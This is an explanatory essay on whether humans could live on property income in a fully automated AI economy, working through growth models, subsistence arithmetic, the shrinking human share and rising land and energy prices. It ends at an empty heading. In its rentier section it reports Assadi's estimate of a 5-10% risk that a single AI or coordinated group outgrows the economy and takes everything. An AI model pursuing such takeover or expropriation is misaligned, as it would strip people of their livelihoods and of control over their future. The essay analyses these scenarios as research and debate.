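# Would respected property rights be enough for humans to survive in an AI economy?

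## What has to hold for people to live on what they own

Most people today get most of their income from work. If AI systems and robots came to do every job better and more cheaply than people, that income could shrink to almost nothing, and people would have to rely on what they own and what others give them. Several economists and writers on AI think this could go very well, with machines doing the work and humans living off their land, houses and shares in companies, much as landlords and pensioners do now. This would require AI systems to respect human property, and much of the debate is about whether they would. A separate question is whether people could keep everything they own and still become too poor to stay alive.

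Suppose a couple own their home outright and have $400,000 saved in a fund that holds shares in many companies. Machines can do any work the couple could do, and for less money. To stay alive, the couple need a subsistence basket of food, water, shelter, energy and medical care. Their home provides the shelter. It is an in-kind holding, meaning that they own the thing they consume rather than money to buy it with. The rest of the basket costs $12,000 a year. If the fund pays 4% a year, they receive $16,000, which is enough to cover it.

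### What property law rules out and what it permits

The assumption that property rights are honored means that nobody seizes, steals or destroys what the couple own, nobody kills them for their house, and everyone keeps their contracts.

*The case for AI property rights* (Guive Assadi, 2026) gives one reason to think AI systems might behave this way. The other 49 American states could take Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, because they could change the law and could win a war over it. Assadi argues that they don't because everyone else would then fear being next, and would stop working and investing. AI systems that earned wages and held property would have the same reason not to take humans' property, even from humans who no longer produce anything.

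Even if all of that holds, the couple are still exposed. Property law protects what they own from being taken, but it does not protect its market value or guarantee what the proceeds will buy. A company that runs data centers may offer the local utility more for electricity than the couple can pay. New firms may win customers from the existing firms in their fund. The state may lawfully raise the tax on their home, which they must pay in cash. Assadi's example of a weak owner living safely beside a strong one is a man who sells ice cream on the beach and need not fear that Amazon will expropriate him. His cart and stock are safe in that sense, but Amazon could still rent his spot at a price he cannot match.

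### Wages, property income and transfers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a June 2026 conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, said that about 60% of the economy goes to wages. The rest is property income: rent, interest, dividends and profits. Governments then redistribute some of the total through transfers, such as pensions and welfare payments.

While wages are this large, a person who owns nothing can live, and a person who loses their savings can go back to work. If wages fell below the cost of living, which *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) says full automation might cause, work would no longer support either of them. Ownership would then matter far more than it does now, because people who ran through their assets would have no way to rebuild them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that neither they nor their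 heirs could ever really recover, and suggests that, without other redistribution, governments might have to cap how fast people spend so that they don't sell what their families will need forever.

Transfers could fill the gap, but a parliament that votes for a pension can later cut it without violating anyone's property rights. Imas told Patel that under a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, people who can no longer earn would depend on whoever holds office for their basic needs. He thought giving people shares of capital would be safer in this respect, though someone would have to choose the companies in the portfolio and could choose badly.

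### The survival condition

For a person with no saleable labor, the requirement is this:

**property income + sustainable sales of assets + transfers ≥ price of the subsistence basket**

What people own has to support them year after year. A sale is sustainable if the owner can keep making similar sales for the rest of their life. Selling a few shares a year from a fund is sustainable if the fund grows faster than the owner sells. Selling a home usually isn't, because the seller then has to pay rent.

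The couple's accounts illustrate several ways the condition can fail. The figures below are invented and leave out transfers. They assume that after each change, the return and the price of the basket stay constant and the household sells shares to cover any shortfall.

| Case | Savings | Return | Property income | Price of basket | Savings last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $400,000 | 4% | $16,000 | $12,000 | indefinitely |
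| Income falls | $400,000 | 2.5% | $10,000 | $12,000 | 72 years |
| Prices outrun income | $400,000 | 8% | $32,000 | $36,000 | 28 years |
| Too little at the start | $50,000 | 8% | $4,000 | $12,000 | 5 years |

In the case where income falls, the companies in the fund have lost business to newer ones, and the couple are short by $2,000 a year. Their savings cover the gap for the rest of their lives, but their children inherit nothing. In the case where prices outrun income, the couple's income doubles but buys less food than before, even though no one has taken any of their property. The last row shows their neighbors, who also own a home but have only $50,000. They earn the same 8% return and pay the original price for the basket, but they run out of money in five years. A transfer of $8,000 a year would prevent that.

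Prices need not jump once and then stop. Suppose the basket costs *P* next year and its price then rises at a steady rate *g*, while savings earn a total return *r*. The sum needed to pay for the basket forever is

*A* = *P* / (*r* − *g*)

With a 4% return and a constant price, the couple need $300,000, and they have $400,000. If the price rises by 2% a year, they need $600,000, and their savings run out after 56 years, even though they finish the first year with $4,000 left over. As *g* gets close to *r*, the required sum grows without limit. A surplus today is therefore weak evidence of safety, which depends on whether savings keep growing faster than the price of staying alive, and by how much.

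The same formula supports the optimists' best argument. At a constant price, the neighbors could live on $50,000 if it returned 24% a year. That return would be extraordinary now. But Trammell told Patel that an economy productive enough to automate most work would probably have very high returns, or rapidly falling prices for machine-made goods, so that "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people." He may well be right about people who have some savings, but high returns wouldn't help people who start with nothing.

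### A smaller share can be a larger amount

Many warnings about AI and property concern the human share, meaning humans' fraction of all wealth or income. Even if nobody takes anything from humans, their share can be diluted when other owners' wealth grows faster. In a simple example from Beren Millidge, who writes on AI, existing owners capture 99% of new value in each round of growth and 1% goes to newcomers, so the original owners' share shrinks geometrically toward zero.

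If humans start out owning everything, and their share falls by 1% each round while the whole economy grows by 5%, they own half of everything after 69 rounds. But the economy is then 29 times as large, so they have more than 14 times what they started with. Millidge accepts this, and thinks it possible that almost all humans will live in great abundance while their share approaches zero. He worries about the shrinking share mainly because humans would lose control of the future.

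The human share does not appear in the survival condition, but it can still matter through prices. When other buyers get richer and want more of something that producers can easily make more of, output rises and the couple need not go short. If nobody can make more of it, as with land in a particular place, the richer buyers can take a growing part of the fixed supply. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one good that machines make ever more cheaply and another in fixed supply. In that model, a production cost near zero is not enough for abundance. Once people's demand for the automated good has settled, each person's share of access is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of the scarce assets. So dilution endangers the couple's survival only to the extent that their basket contains things producers cannot make more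 of.

### Humanity as a whole and each person in it

Each person has to meet the survival condition individually. If a hundred people together receive $10 million a year in property income, the average is $100,000, more than eight times the price of the basket. But if 25 of them own nothing, those 25 starve unless somebody gives them money. That proportion is plausible, since Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

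Average consumption can rise while some households lose out, even when nobody is close to starving. In one scenario modeled in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises productivity, the capital stock and total consumption, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without automation.

Optimists about automation also see this problem. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy run by computer emulations of human brains, in which all humans must retire but "collectively, humans are rich and get richer fast." He also advises making sure that everyone has assets or insurance to cover their needs, which suggests that collective wealth would not be enough. Barnett and colleagues work at Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about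 full automation as soon as possible. They write that people with negligible capital might "perhaps even starve."

Barnett and colleagues consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, because countries have spent a growing part of their income on welfare as they became richer. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but it is a forecast about voters and governments and doesn't rely on property rights. Welfare in rich countries also offers little to people in poor ones, who have no claim on those taxes. Barnett and colleagues liken the future of humanity to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and only citizens can draw most government benefits. In their comparison AI systems take the place of the migrants, but humans without property or the right citizenship might also be excluded from benefits.

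The human species could therefore survive even if a great many people died, as long as enough owners could feed themselves and raise children.

### Rentiers, retirees and their critics

The hopeful picture goes back at least to a 2009 post by Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he cares mostly that the locals obey the law and respect property. Hanson thought the world would be so rich that human "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place in it, though perhaps not a central one.

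Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, goes further. He told Daniel Filan in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that humans could be "pure rentiers," people who live entirely on property income. They might own land, ordinary companies and suppliers of chips or data, but not the AI systems, which would own themselves. He expects AI systems to end up with most property more or less whatever humans do, since they will earn higher wages and invest them. Even with property rights for AIs, he puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at around 5 to 10%. He mainly has in mind a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that outgrows the rest of the economy so quickly that it can take everything. His estimate covers only the breakdown of property rights, so it leaves out people who might go hungry while those rights hold.

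Patel relies on transfers as well as ownership. He wants AI systems to have a stake in existing law so that human shareholdings are still honored and governments can tax AIs to pay for a basic income. He compares the AIs to an American worker with a six-figure salary who, by his figure, pays about a fifth of it to support old people the worker has never met. The worker pays because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. Patel adds that this would stop being true at a tax rate of 99%. There is therefore a limit to how much AIs could be taxed under this arrangement, and he does not show that the limit is high enough to cover what every human would need.

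Millidge doubts that ownership will keep humans in a commanding position, partly because landed aristocracies lost theirs during industrialization. He is less sure about bare survival, which he thinks will depend on how fiercely AI systems compete with one another and how much their demand for resources overlaps with that of humans. He says humans could be priced out of energy, for example.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, are gloomier. They describe AI systems multiplying and bidding up the price of land and energy until ordinary people can no longer afford them. They assume that the social and economic system survives the arrival of superhuman AI. In their account, the harm comes from the rising price of the basket, and property rights don't protect the couple from that even when they are honored.

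## Growth models: can a shrinking share still support people?

Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds machines that can replace workers to a standard growth model, which is a set of equations for how output rises as people invest part of it. The model economy makes a single product that people can either consume or turn into more capital. Food and land have no separate prices, so they cannot become expensive. This makes the model useful for studying the effect of a shrinking human share by itself.

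### Wages that fall with the price of computers

Output *Y* depends on four things:

**Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ**

*L* is labor, *M* is ordinary computers, *K* is all other capital (such as factories, roads and education) and *A* is the general level of technology. The exponents give each input's weight. If labor's exponent, α, is 0.25, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.25%, and competing employers pay about a quarter of output in wages.

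Hanson then lets two kinds of worker supply the labor, so that *L* = *H* + *U*. People contribute *H*, and machines that can do a person's job contribute *U*. Investors can buy as much *U* as they like at the price of computers, *P*.

While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise in step with output per person. Once *P* is low enough, investors start building machine workers, and they continue until

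**wage = P × (interest rate + rate at which P is falling)**

An investor who buys a machine worker has to earn interest on the money plus the value the machine loses as new ones get cheaper. Employers won't pay a person more than this total for the same work. If the interest rate is steady and *P* falls at a steady pace, wages fall at the same pace. In Hanson's example *P* halves every two years, so a wage that started at $50,000 a year would fall below the $12,000 cost of the couple's basket after just over four years.

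Output speeds up at the same time. Hanson gives labor a weight of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. General technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and a price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7%. Steady growth before and after machine workers arrive is then:

- before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year
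- after: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

Before the change, labor can grow only as fast as the human population. Afterwards, labor's weight of 0.25 is added to that of computers, and investors can add labor as fast as computers get cheaper. The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to about 18 months.

Hanson chose these inputs, so 45% is an illustration, not a forecast. He considered 45% conservative because technology in the model improves no faster when the economy booms. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, cutting human labor's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. But he left out depreciation and let investors build machines instantly. He also cited a projection from historical trends that growth would speed up this much around 2025, which did not happen.

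Hanson noted that human incomes could soar even with wages below subsistence "if humans retain a constant fraction of capital", perhaps including a claim on machine workers' earnings. With output growing at 45% a year and the population at 1.5%, property income per person would double about every 19 months.

The model does not guarantee the constant fraction. Hanson needed a steady interest rate, which he suggested would hold if, for example, all investors were equally patient. If people and AIs are equally patient, earn the same return and live on property income alone, their wealth grows at the same rate and nobody's share changes. Dilution comes from differences among owners, which Hanson left out.

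### When AI wealth grows faster

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider what would follow if AIs could do every valuable task better than people, managed their own earnings and respected human property. They expect a human economy and an AI economy to exist side by side, each accumulating machines, with the human share of the total gradually shrinking toward zero. They add that humans would no longer benefit from faster growth. A falling share is not enough to establish that second claim, as some simple algebra shows.

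Suppose human wealth earns a return *r* and humans spend a fraction *c* of it each year. Human wealth then grows at the rate *h* = *r* − *c*. AI wealth grows at a rate *a*, which includes any wages the AIs save. After *t* years,

**human wealth ÷ AI wealth = starting ratio × e^((h − a)t)**

If *a* stays above *h* by any fixed margin, the ratio and the human share both go to zero. In the table, humans start with 90 of 100 units of wealth. Their wealth grows at a continuous rate of 5% a year, while AI wealth grows at a continuous rate of 30%.

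| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 116 | 45 | 72% |
| 10 | 148 | 201 | 42% |
| 20 | 245 | 4,034 | 6% |
| 30 | 403 | 81,031 | 0.5% |

The AIs' total wealth overtakes humans' before the end of the ninth year. After 20 years humans own about 6% of all wealth, but human wealth has grown 2.7-fold. By year 30 humans own half a percent. If the couple's savings kept pace with total human wealth, their $400,000 would by then be worth almost $1.8 million.

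Human wealth falls only if people spend more than their return (*c* > *r*). The AIs' growth rate does not appear in that condition. If the AIs had grown at 100% a year, the human share after 20 years would be about one part in 20 million, but people would still own the same 245 units. In this arithmetic, AI growth can harm them only by changing *r* or *c*.

These figures are for total wealth. If the human population grows 1.5% a year, as in Hanson's example, wealth per person grows 3.5% a year and doubles in 20 years, while total wealth doubles in 14. Large families could reduce wealth per person more. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that a rich person could use artificial wombs and robot nannies to have thousands of children, and split a fortune thousands of ways.

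The spending rate also differs between households, because the basket costs the same for rich and poor. The couple's $12,000 is 3% of their savings, but it would be 24% of their neighbors' $50,000. If the price stays constant and savings return 8%, a household that buys only the basket needs $150,000 to pay for it forever. A household with more than that gets richer, and one with less eventually runs out of money. The human total can therefore grow by 5% a year while every household below the threshold goes broke.

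### Why human owners might earn less

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) is mainly about inequality among people, but its reasoning applies to any set of owners. Trammell and Patel first explain why saving has not so far made the rich ever richer relative to everyone else. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. So when capital grew faster than the number of workers, each extra machine earned less and wages rose. Robots that can operate other robots would remove this limit, because extra machines would no longer need extra workers.

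Inequality would then settle at a very high level if all owners had the same tax rate, saving rate and rate of return, and suffered no shocks to their wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 is equality and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest they know of in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to be even higher than 0.95, since the wealthiest will probably save at a higher rate and earn higher returns.

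Astral Codex Ten describes a more reassuring case, in which everyone keeps the same share because they have about equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return. They would also have to spend the same fraction of their wealth, since an owner who reinvests everything would still pull away from one who spends 5% a year.

Returns may well differ too. Some investments have fixed costs that only large investors can bear, and much growth comes from young private firms that take customers from established ones. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They expect the share to keep rising if more of a firm's value lies in technology that outsiders can't assess. They also point out that if a few owners held nearly all wealth, few companies would list on the stock market to raise the little money everyone else had.

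*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy in which workers' savings fund part of the investment in automation, though automation may reduce those savings. It defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI labor can pay for all further automation. In the model, a far-sighted investor starts to rely less on workers' money while that money is still worth having. Breakaway takes nothing from human owners, since people may own the machines. But after it, AI wealth could keep growing even if workers had stopped saving, so a shortage of human money would not slow dilution.

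A model by the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, shows how exclusion from private firms could turn a falling share into a falling amount. Chen specified the model and had AI agents write most of the paper. Households can buy listed AI stocks but not founders' stakes or shares in firms that do not exist yet. A sudden advance in AI multiplies total consumption by 1 + η and the household share by φ, so households lose out if

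**φ × (1 + η) < 1**

In the worked case, total consumption rises by 50% and the household share halves, so households consume 25% less than before (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). Both changes are assumptions. Most of the loss in the model is lost wages. A household becomes poorer when its job disappears and it had been unable to buy assets that would have compensated it. A household that already lived on property income would not lose in this way unless the advance also hurt the assets it held.

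That could happen if the advance creates new kinds of capital and makes old ones obsolete. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel gives this as one reason why the Rockefellers' descendants don't own everything. Most of the value created over the past century came from a small part of the economy that existed at its start, and a family could easily miss that part before there were index funds. A reader's comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, drawing on Millidge, predicts the same for humans in general, since AIs will know more about which new assets matter. Some of those assets may never be for sale, such as AIs that own themselves, as Assadi proposes.

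Trammell is less worried about access. He told Patel that, excluding the smallest US firms, private companies make up well under 20% of total market value, and that AI might make it cheaper to go public. Even people who missed the best investments would be safe if ordinary ones paid enough. The danger is that their portfolios could lose value. Growiec and colleagues' picture of separate human and AI economies bears on this risk. They expect the human economy to be relatively stagnant because it combines human-owned machines with human minds. If people could instead rent those machines to AI firms, or buy shares in the firms, they would receive some of the faster-growing AI economy's returns.

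Poor decisions could also lower returns. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Trammell and Patel assume people will invest sensibly in a world where AIs far outthink them. A person who freely signs a bad contract loses money without any breach of property rights.

### Selection in favor of owners who save

Even if most AIs had no interest in getting rich, the few that did could end up with nearly everything. Trammell gave Patel the example of two people who start equally rich. One soon has all the capital they want, but the other always wants more, so they save more and eventually own most of the wealth. Imas objected that few people want wealth for its own sake, and that industrial magnates have tended to spend their money on things like libraries. Trammell replied that some people have always wanted wealth for its own sake, but they haven't taken over because their heirs squandered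 the money or their foundations spent it. An AI that does not die would not have to leave its wealth to heirs or a foundation.

The essay lists who would "inherit the earth": owners who start out richest, are most patient, can commit themselves to saving, and take the right amount of risk. For the right amount of risk, Trammell and Patel refer to the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on risky investments so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. They advise anyone who isn't already rich but wants a large share of future wealth to take unusually big risks, though such a person will "probably go bust". This is bad advice for someone who only wants to eat. If the couple kept their money in safe assets, their share of the world's wealth could shrink to almost nothing and they could still afford the basket, while a failed gamble could take them below the threshold.

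Nobody knows how patient AIs would be as owners. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), language models answered a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Claude and Gemini both had a discount rate of 0.0016 per day, roughly a tenth of the human figure. At that rate, $100 a year from now is worth about $63 today, compared with about $15 at ten times that rate.

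This is weak evidence about how AIs would save. Someone who would accept $63 now instead of $100 next year is asking for a return of nearly 60%, so the answers don't translate directly into behavior in financial markets. Two Qwen models also became about 1.6 times as impatient when told to answer as heroin users, so the result depends partly on instructions. Older models gave the opposite result. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), which covers 217 choices with delays of up to 50 years, every model tested was less patient than humans. But the selection argument requires only that some AIs save persistently, even if AIs aren't patient on average, and a company could instruct its AI to reinvest everything.

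### If accumulation reaches a limit

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital would accumulate forever. Owners add machines only if the next one would earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Albrecht puts that reward at 3 to 5% a year and thinks advanced AI hardware might lose 30% of its value annually, mostly because better models make it obsolete. The next machine would then have to earn at least 33% a year, however many already existed. If it would earn less, the capital stock would stop growing. Capital owners might receive 70 or 80% of all income, but workers would still receive the rest.

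Albrecht is right that AI wealth need not grow at 30% indefinitely. His conclusion about workers is less secure, because he holds the number of workers fixed. In Hanson's model, investors can build more workers, so wages can collapse at any level of capital. Albrecht allows for this, but only if machines can replace people perfectly in every task, which he considers extreme.

His point about obsolescence also matters to anyone living on income from property. Suppose the couple put their $400,000 into AI hardware that earns 34% and loses 30% of its value each year. They receive $136,000 in rent but must reinvest $120,000 to keep what they have. That leaves $16,000, a net return of 4%. If they spent even a quarter of the rent, they would run down their savings.

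A limit on the total capital stock would not protect each owner's share of it. In Albrecht's model, once the capital stock stops growing, the return after depreciation equals the rate savers require. If some owners require a lower return than others, then under Ramsey's conjecture, as stated in *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), only the most patient owner holds any capital and everyone else lives on wages.

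Suppose humans require a 4% return to keep investing and some AIs require only 1%. At a return of 4% the AIs keep investing, and each new machine earns a little less than the one before, so the return falls toward 1%. People who still spend 3 or 4% of their wealth each year then spend more than they earn, and their wealth shrinks until it is gone. AI accumulation therefore reduces the amount of wealth humans own as well as their share, although nobody takes anything from them. Without wages, they would be destitute.

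Impatient people would suffer this even if they started out rich, and thrifty people might too if they started with too little. At a 1% return, the couple's savings earn $4,000 a year, and if they buy only the basket, their money lasts about 40 years. They would need $1.2 million to buy the basket from the return alone. So the people most at risk may be those who live comfortably on high returns during the boom but have not saved enough by the time it ends.

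Ramsey's conjecture depends on fixed differences in patience. The 2016 paper's own model drops that assumption and has owners respond strategically to one another. In that model, every owner can keep some capital. People could also become thriftier as returns fall.

### People who own nothing

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson questions why it should matter who owns the robots, since everyone can have everything if robots can do every job for everyone. His reasoning shows that robots could feed everyone, but people with no income would still depend on someone giving them food.

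Mowshowitz, who usually has little patience with worries about inequality, makes this point against those who would leave everything to markets. Prices would fall, he writes, "and then anyone without enough capital starves anyway". He would happily live in a world where others owned galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now. He also thinks a very small tax could support everyone. Hanson's numbers are consistent with a small tax. If feeding and housing the whole population took 10% of output today, it would take about 0.13% after ten years of growth at 45%, provided the basket's price stayed the same. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone would levy the tax.

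Thompson also expects people to keep paying for human company and human-made art. Hanson considered a version of this in which some jobs stay exclusively human and labor's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. Output then doubles every 27 months, and wages grow with it. If the weight fell all at once, wages would first drop by four-fifths and take about five and a half years to recover. People without savings would need help during those years, but could then live better from work than they do now.

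Trammell thinks spending on human services might fall below 5% of output, because new machine-made products would keep appearing for people to buy instead. But wages, like wealth, can rise while their share of output falls. If the share shrank by 10% a year and output grew by 31%, total pay would still grow by about 21%. Imas sees no reason to expect AIs to prefer dealing with people, so the customers for human services would mostly be human. People without property might therefore be able to live by working for those who have it, as long as the owners stayed wealthy.

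Mowshowitz predicts that if AIs can own capital, they will end up with all of it, even if they respect human property. The algebra supports his prediction about shares, provided some AIs' capital keeps growing faster than that of human owners, but it doesn't imply that humans will own less in absolute terms than they do now. He and Thompson also doubt that property law would survive in such a world, which is an objection to the assumption that property rights would be respected.

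### Dilution when prices do not rise

For survival, wealth and all of these growth rates should be measured in baskets. Trammell told Patel to imagine one robot turning into 100 within a year. The return, counted in robots, is close to 10,000%, but if the price of a robot falls by 99% over the same year, the owner can buy no more food than before. A family whose robot fleet grows 5% a year while robot prices fall 30% a year is getting poorer quickly.

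Falling prices can also help, if they are the prices of things people need. At a constant price, the neighbors would need a 24% return to keep buying the basket. If its price fell by 20% a year, a 4% return would be enough, since $12,000 ÷ (0.04 + 0.20) is $50,000.

So if the prices of the goods in the basket do not rise, a household is safe at any human share above zero, as long as its property income covers the basket and it spends no more than that income. A household with too little wealth to cover the basket this way, and no wages or transfers, eventually runs out even if humans own everything. A falling human share does not change either result by itself, but the saving that causes it can lower returns, which raises the amount of wealth a household needs.

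## Models with fixed resources: what happens when land and energy become dear

In the growth models discussed so far, investors can make more of everything that production requires, so nothing in the basket has to become more expensive. Land and sunlight are fixed resources, which investment cannot increase. Machines need land to stand on and energy to run, and people need both to grow food. If the machines multiply, they will compete with people for the same supply.

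### Machine workers on a fixed amount of land

Korinek and Stiglitz begin with a model that has no fixed resource:

**Y = F(K, H + M)**

Output *Y* depends on capital *K* and on labor, which is the sum of human labor *H* and machine labor *M*, as in Hanson's model. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output.

Suppose someone adds one machine worker while the amount of capital stays the same. Its owner collects its wage, which equals what it adds to output. But every worker now has slightly less capital to work with, so wages fall a little, and the owners of capital gain exactly what the existing workers lose. The higher return then attracts investment. Once capital has grown in proportion to labor, wages return to their original level. People then earn as much as before in absolute terms, though a vanishing share of total income.

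Wages recover only because investors can build more capital. Korinek and Stiglitz's third observation concerns an economy that also needs a resource nobody can produce, such as land. As machines and capital multiply, there is less land for each of them, and investment cannot restore the old ratio. The fixed resource eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the owners of the resource receive the gains.

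People can become worse off even if production needs no land, because they still need somewhere to live. In Korinek and Stiglitz's example, business takes place in the center of a city. Rich property owners take the homes nearby, while workers move to the edge and spend more time commuting. This makes workers' lives worse even if factory output grows forever and their wages keep buying the same quantity of manufactured goods.

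These losses might take a while to appear. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AIs to raise prices only modestly at first, mostly for things people rarely buy directly, such as silicon. People would meanwhile benefit from cheaper goods. Competition for land and energy would become fierce later, so a comfortable first decade would be little evidence of how people would fare in the next few.

### Barnett's model of wages

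Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds land to an equation of the same type as Hanson's. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Output is

**Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1**

Here *L* is labor by people and AIs together, *K* is capital, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one because doubling all three inputs would double output, since a second Earth with identical workers, tools and fields would produce as much as the first. But the supply of land is fixed, and doubling only labor and capital less than doubles output.

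In a competitive market, a worker earns *aY/L*, a unit of capital earns *bY/K* and a hectare of land earns *cY/W*. Barnett does not assign values to the exponents, so the ones here are for illustration. If *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, and labor and capital grow 1,000-fold while technology and land stay constant, output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.8, or about 251. The wage falls to about a quarter of its old level because there are 1,000 times as many workers. Rent per hectare rises about 250-fold because the amount of land is unchanged.

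The results depend on how much weight land has in production:

| Land's weight (*c*) | Rent per hectare | Wage, and return per unit of capital | Improvement in technology that would keep wages level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 708 times as high | 71% of old level | 1.4-fold |
| 0.10 | 501 times as high | 50% of old level | 2-fold |
| 0.20 | 251 times as high | 25% of old level | 4-fold |

With a weight of 0.05, technology has to improve by only about 40% to make up for a 1,000-fold increase in machines. That seems easy. But the table measures wages in general output, and people need some land in particular. The wage divided by the rent is

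**(a/c) × (W/L)**

In every row, a day's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. Improvements in technology (*A*) don't change that, because they raise rents and wages by the same proportion. They can still help people by reducing the amount of land it takes to feed them.

The same algebra shows that when land is fixed, a falling human share can leave people hungry, which need not happen in models without fixed resources. Suppose a woman owns a fraction *s* of all machines and other capital, but no land. With *c* = 0.2, she receives *s* × 80% of output, while all the world's land rents for 20% of it. She can therefore rent at most 4*s* of the land. If her share falls to a tenth of what it was, so does the amount of land she can afford, however rich she has become in other goods.

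### When wages might rise first

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years (before 2045) and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These guesses don't come from the equation, which contains no dates.

His first figure is not higher partly because AGI would do more than add workers. It could also take over research, which would raise *A*, and help build factories and roads. Barnett thinks these effects could keep wages stable or rising for many years, even after companies deploy AGI widely. Regulations might also protect some jobs, some customers would rather deal with a person, and people may not trust AIs to manage or govern. Wages could still crash early if AIs multiply much faster than the things they work with. He notes that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be a monumental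 task.

He is pessimistic about the long run because he thinks technology has a limit. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must eventually slow, and additional AIs would then push wages down.

In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below the cost of living, because workers would starve and employers would have to pay the survivors more. But if an AI can do a person's job on less energy than the person needs, employers can keep paying a wage too low for anyone to live on.

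Barnett stresses that he is forecasting wages, not welfare, and does not claim people will starve. Dividends, government welfare and charity could support them. For a household that lives on property, his forecast is mainly about whether work would still be available as a fallback. But his equation also implies, though he does not discuss it, that the return on a unit of capital falls as far as the wage does. In the example with *c* = 0.2, a shareholder who spends every dividend and never adds to her holdings would lose three-quarters of her income.

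### How much natural resources matter

Natural resources currently receive less than 5% of income, and that share is not appreciably rising, according to Trammell and Korinek's survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025). They consider it unlikely that a hard resource limit will stop growth in the foreseeable future. Even the "rare earth" metals in electronics are spread widely through the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so people could keep extracting them with enough energy.

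If land earns a constant share of a growing economy, landowners receive more each year. Land's low share can therefore be consistent with the remark by Growiec and colleagues that the returns to land have grown significantly in recent decades.

How the resource's share of income changes depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. If they are poor substitutes, growth eventually stalls and the resource's share approaches 100%. Trammell and Korinek mostly analyze a milder case in which the share stays constant, as it does in Barnett's equation. With full automation and a constant resource share of 5%, the economy's steady growth rate is 20 times the rate at which technology improves (1 ÷ 0.05), so technology that improves by 1% a year would produce 20% annual growth.

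In that steady state, if machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages do not grow. Land rent grows 20% a year, as fast as output, and doubles in less than four years. So even where natural resources receive only 5% of income, the amount of land a person could rent on a constant wage would halve about every four years.

The survey also shows how wages could avoid this. Even if technical progress makes only machines more productive, wages still rise if machines are imperfect enough substitutes for people. On the survey's scale, 1 means that the two are interchangeable. With a 5% resource share, the value has to be below 0.95, so a fairly small difference between human and machine work would be enough.

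Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a more pessimistic result with a model in which machines take over tasks from easiest to hardest. Without a fixed resource, wages can rise forever as long as enough hard tasks are left for people, because owners keep adding capital and labor stays scarce relative to it. With a fixed resource, each addition to capital earns less, until owners stop adding more. Automation continues after capital stops growing, so labor eventually becomes abundant relative to capital, and a worker earns no more than a machine doing the same work. This happens in finite time, no matter how many hard tasks remain.

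Korinek and Suh consider a scenario in which automation continues at a steady, traditional pace. If no resource is fixed, wages rise indefinitely. If 10% of output goes to the owners of a fixed resource, wages peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. These dates come from a simulation in which automation is the only kind of technical progress. In a separate version, automated research raises wages explosively. Korinek and Suh think both forces will probably operate, but they do not model them together, so their results do not show which would have the larger effect on wages.

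Song shows that land rents need not rise. When automation makes a product cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on it in total. That leaves them less to spend on land, so rents fall. Rents rise only if total spending on the automated product falls. The exact result assumes that people divide the rest of their money between land and other goods in fixed proportions. It also leaves out Korinek and Stiglitz's main worry, that the machines themselves need land.

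### Comparative advantage

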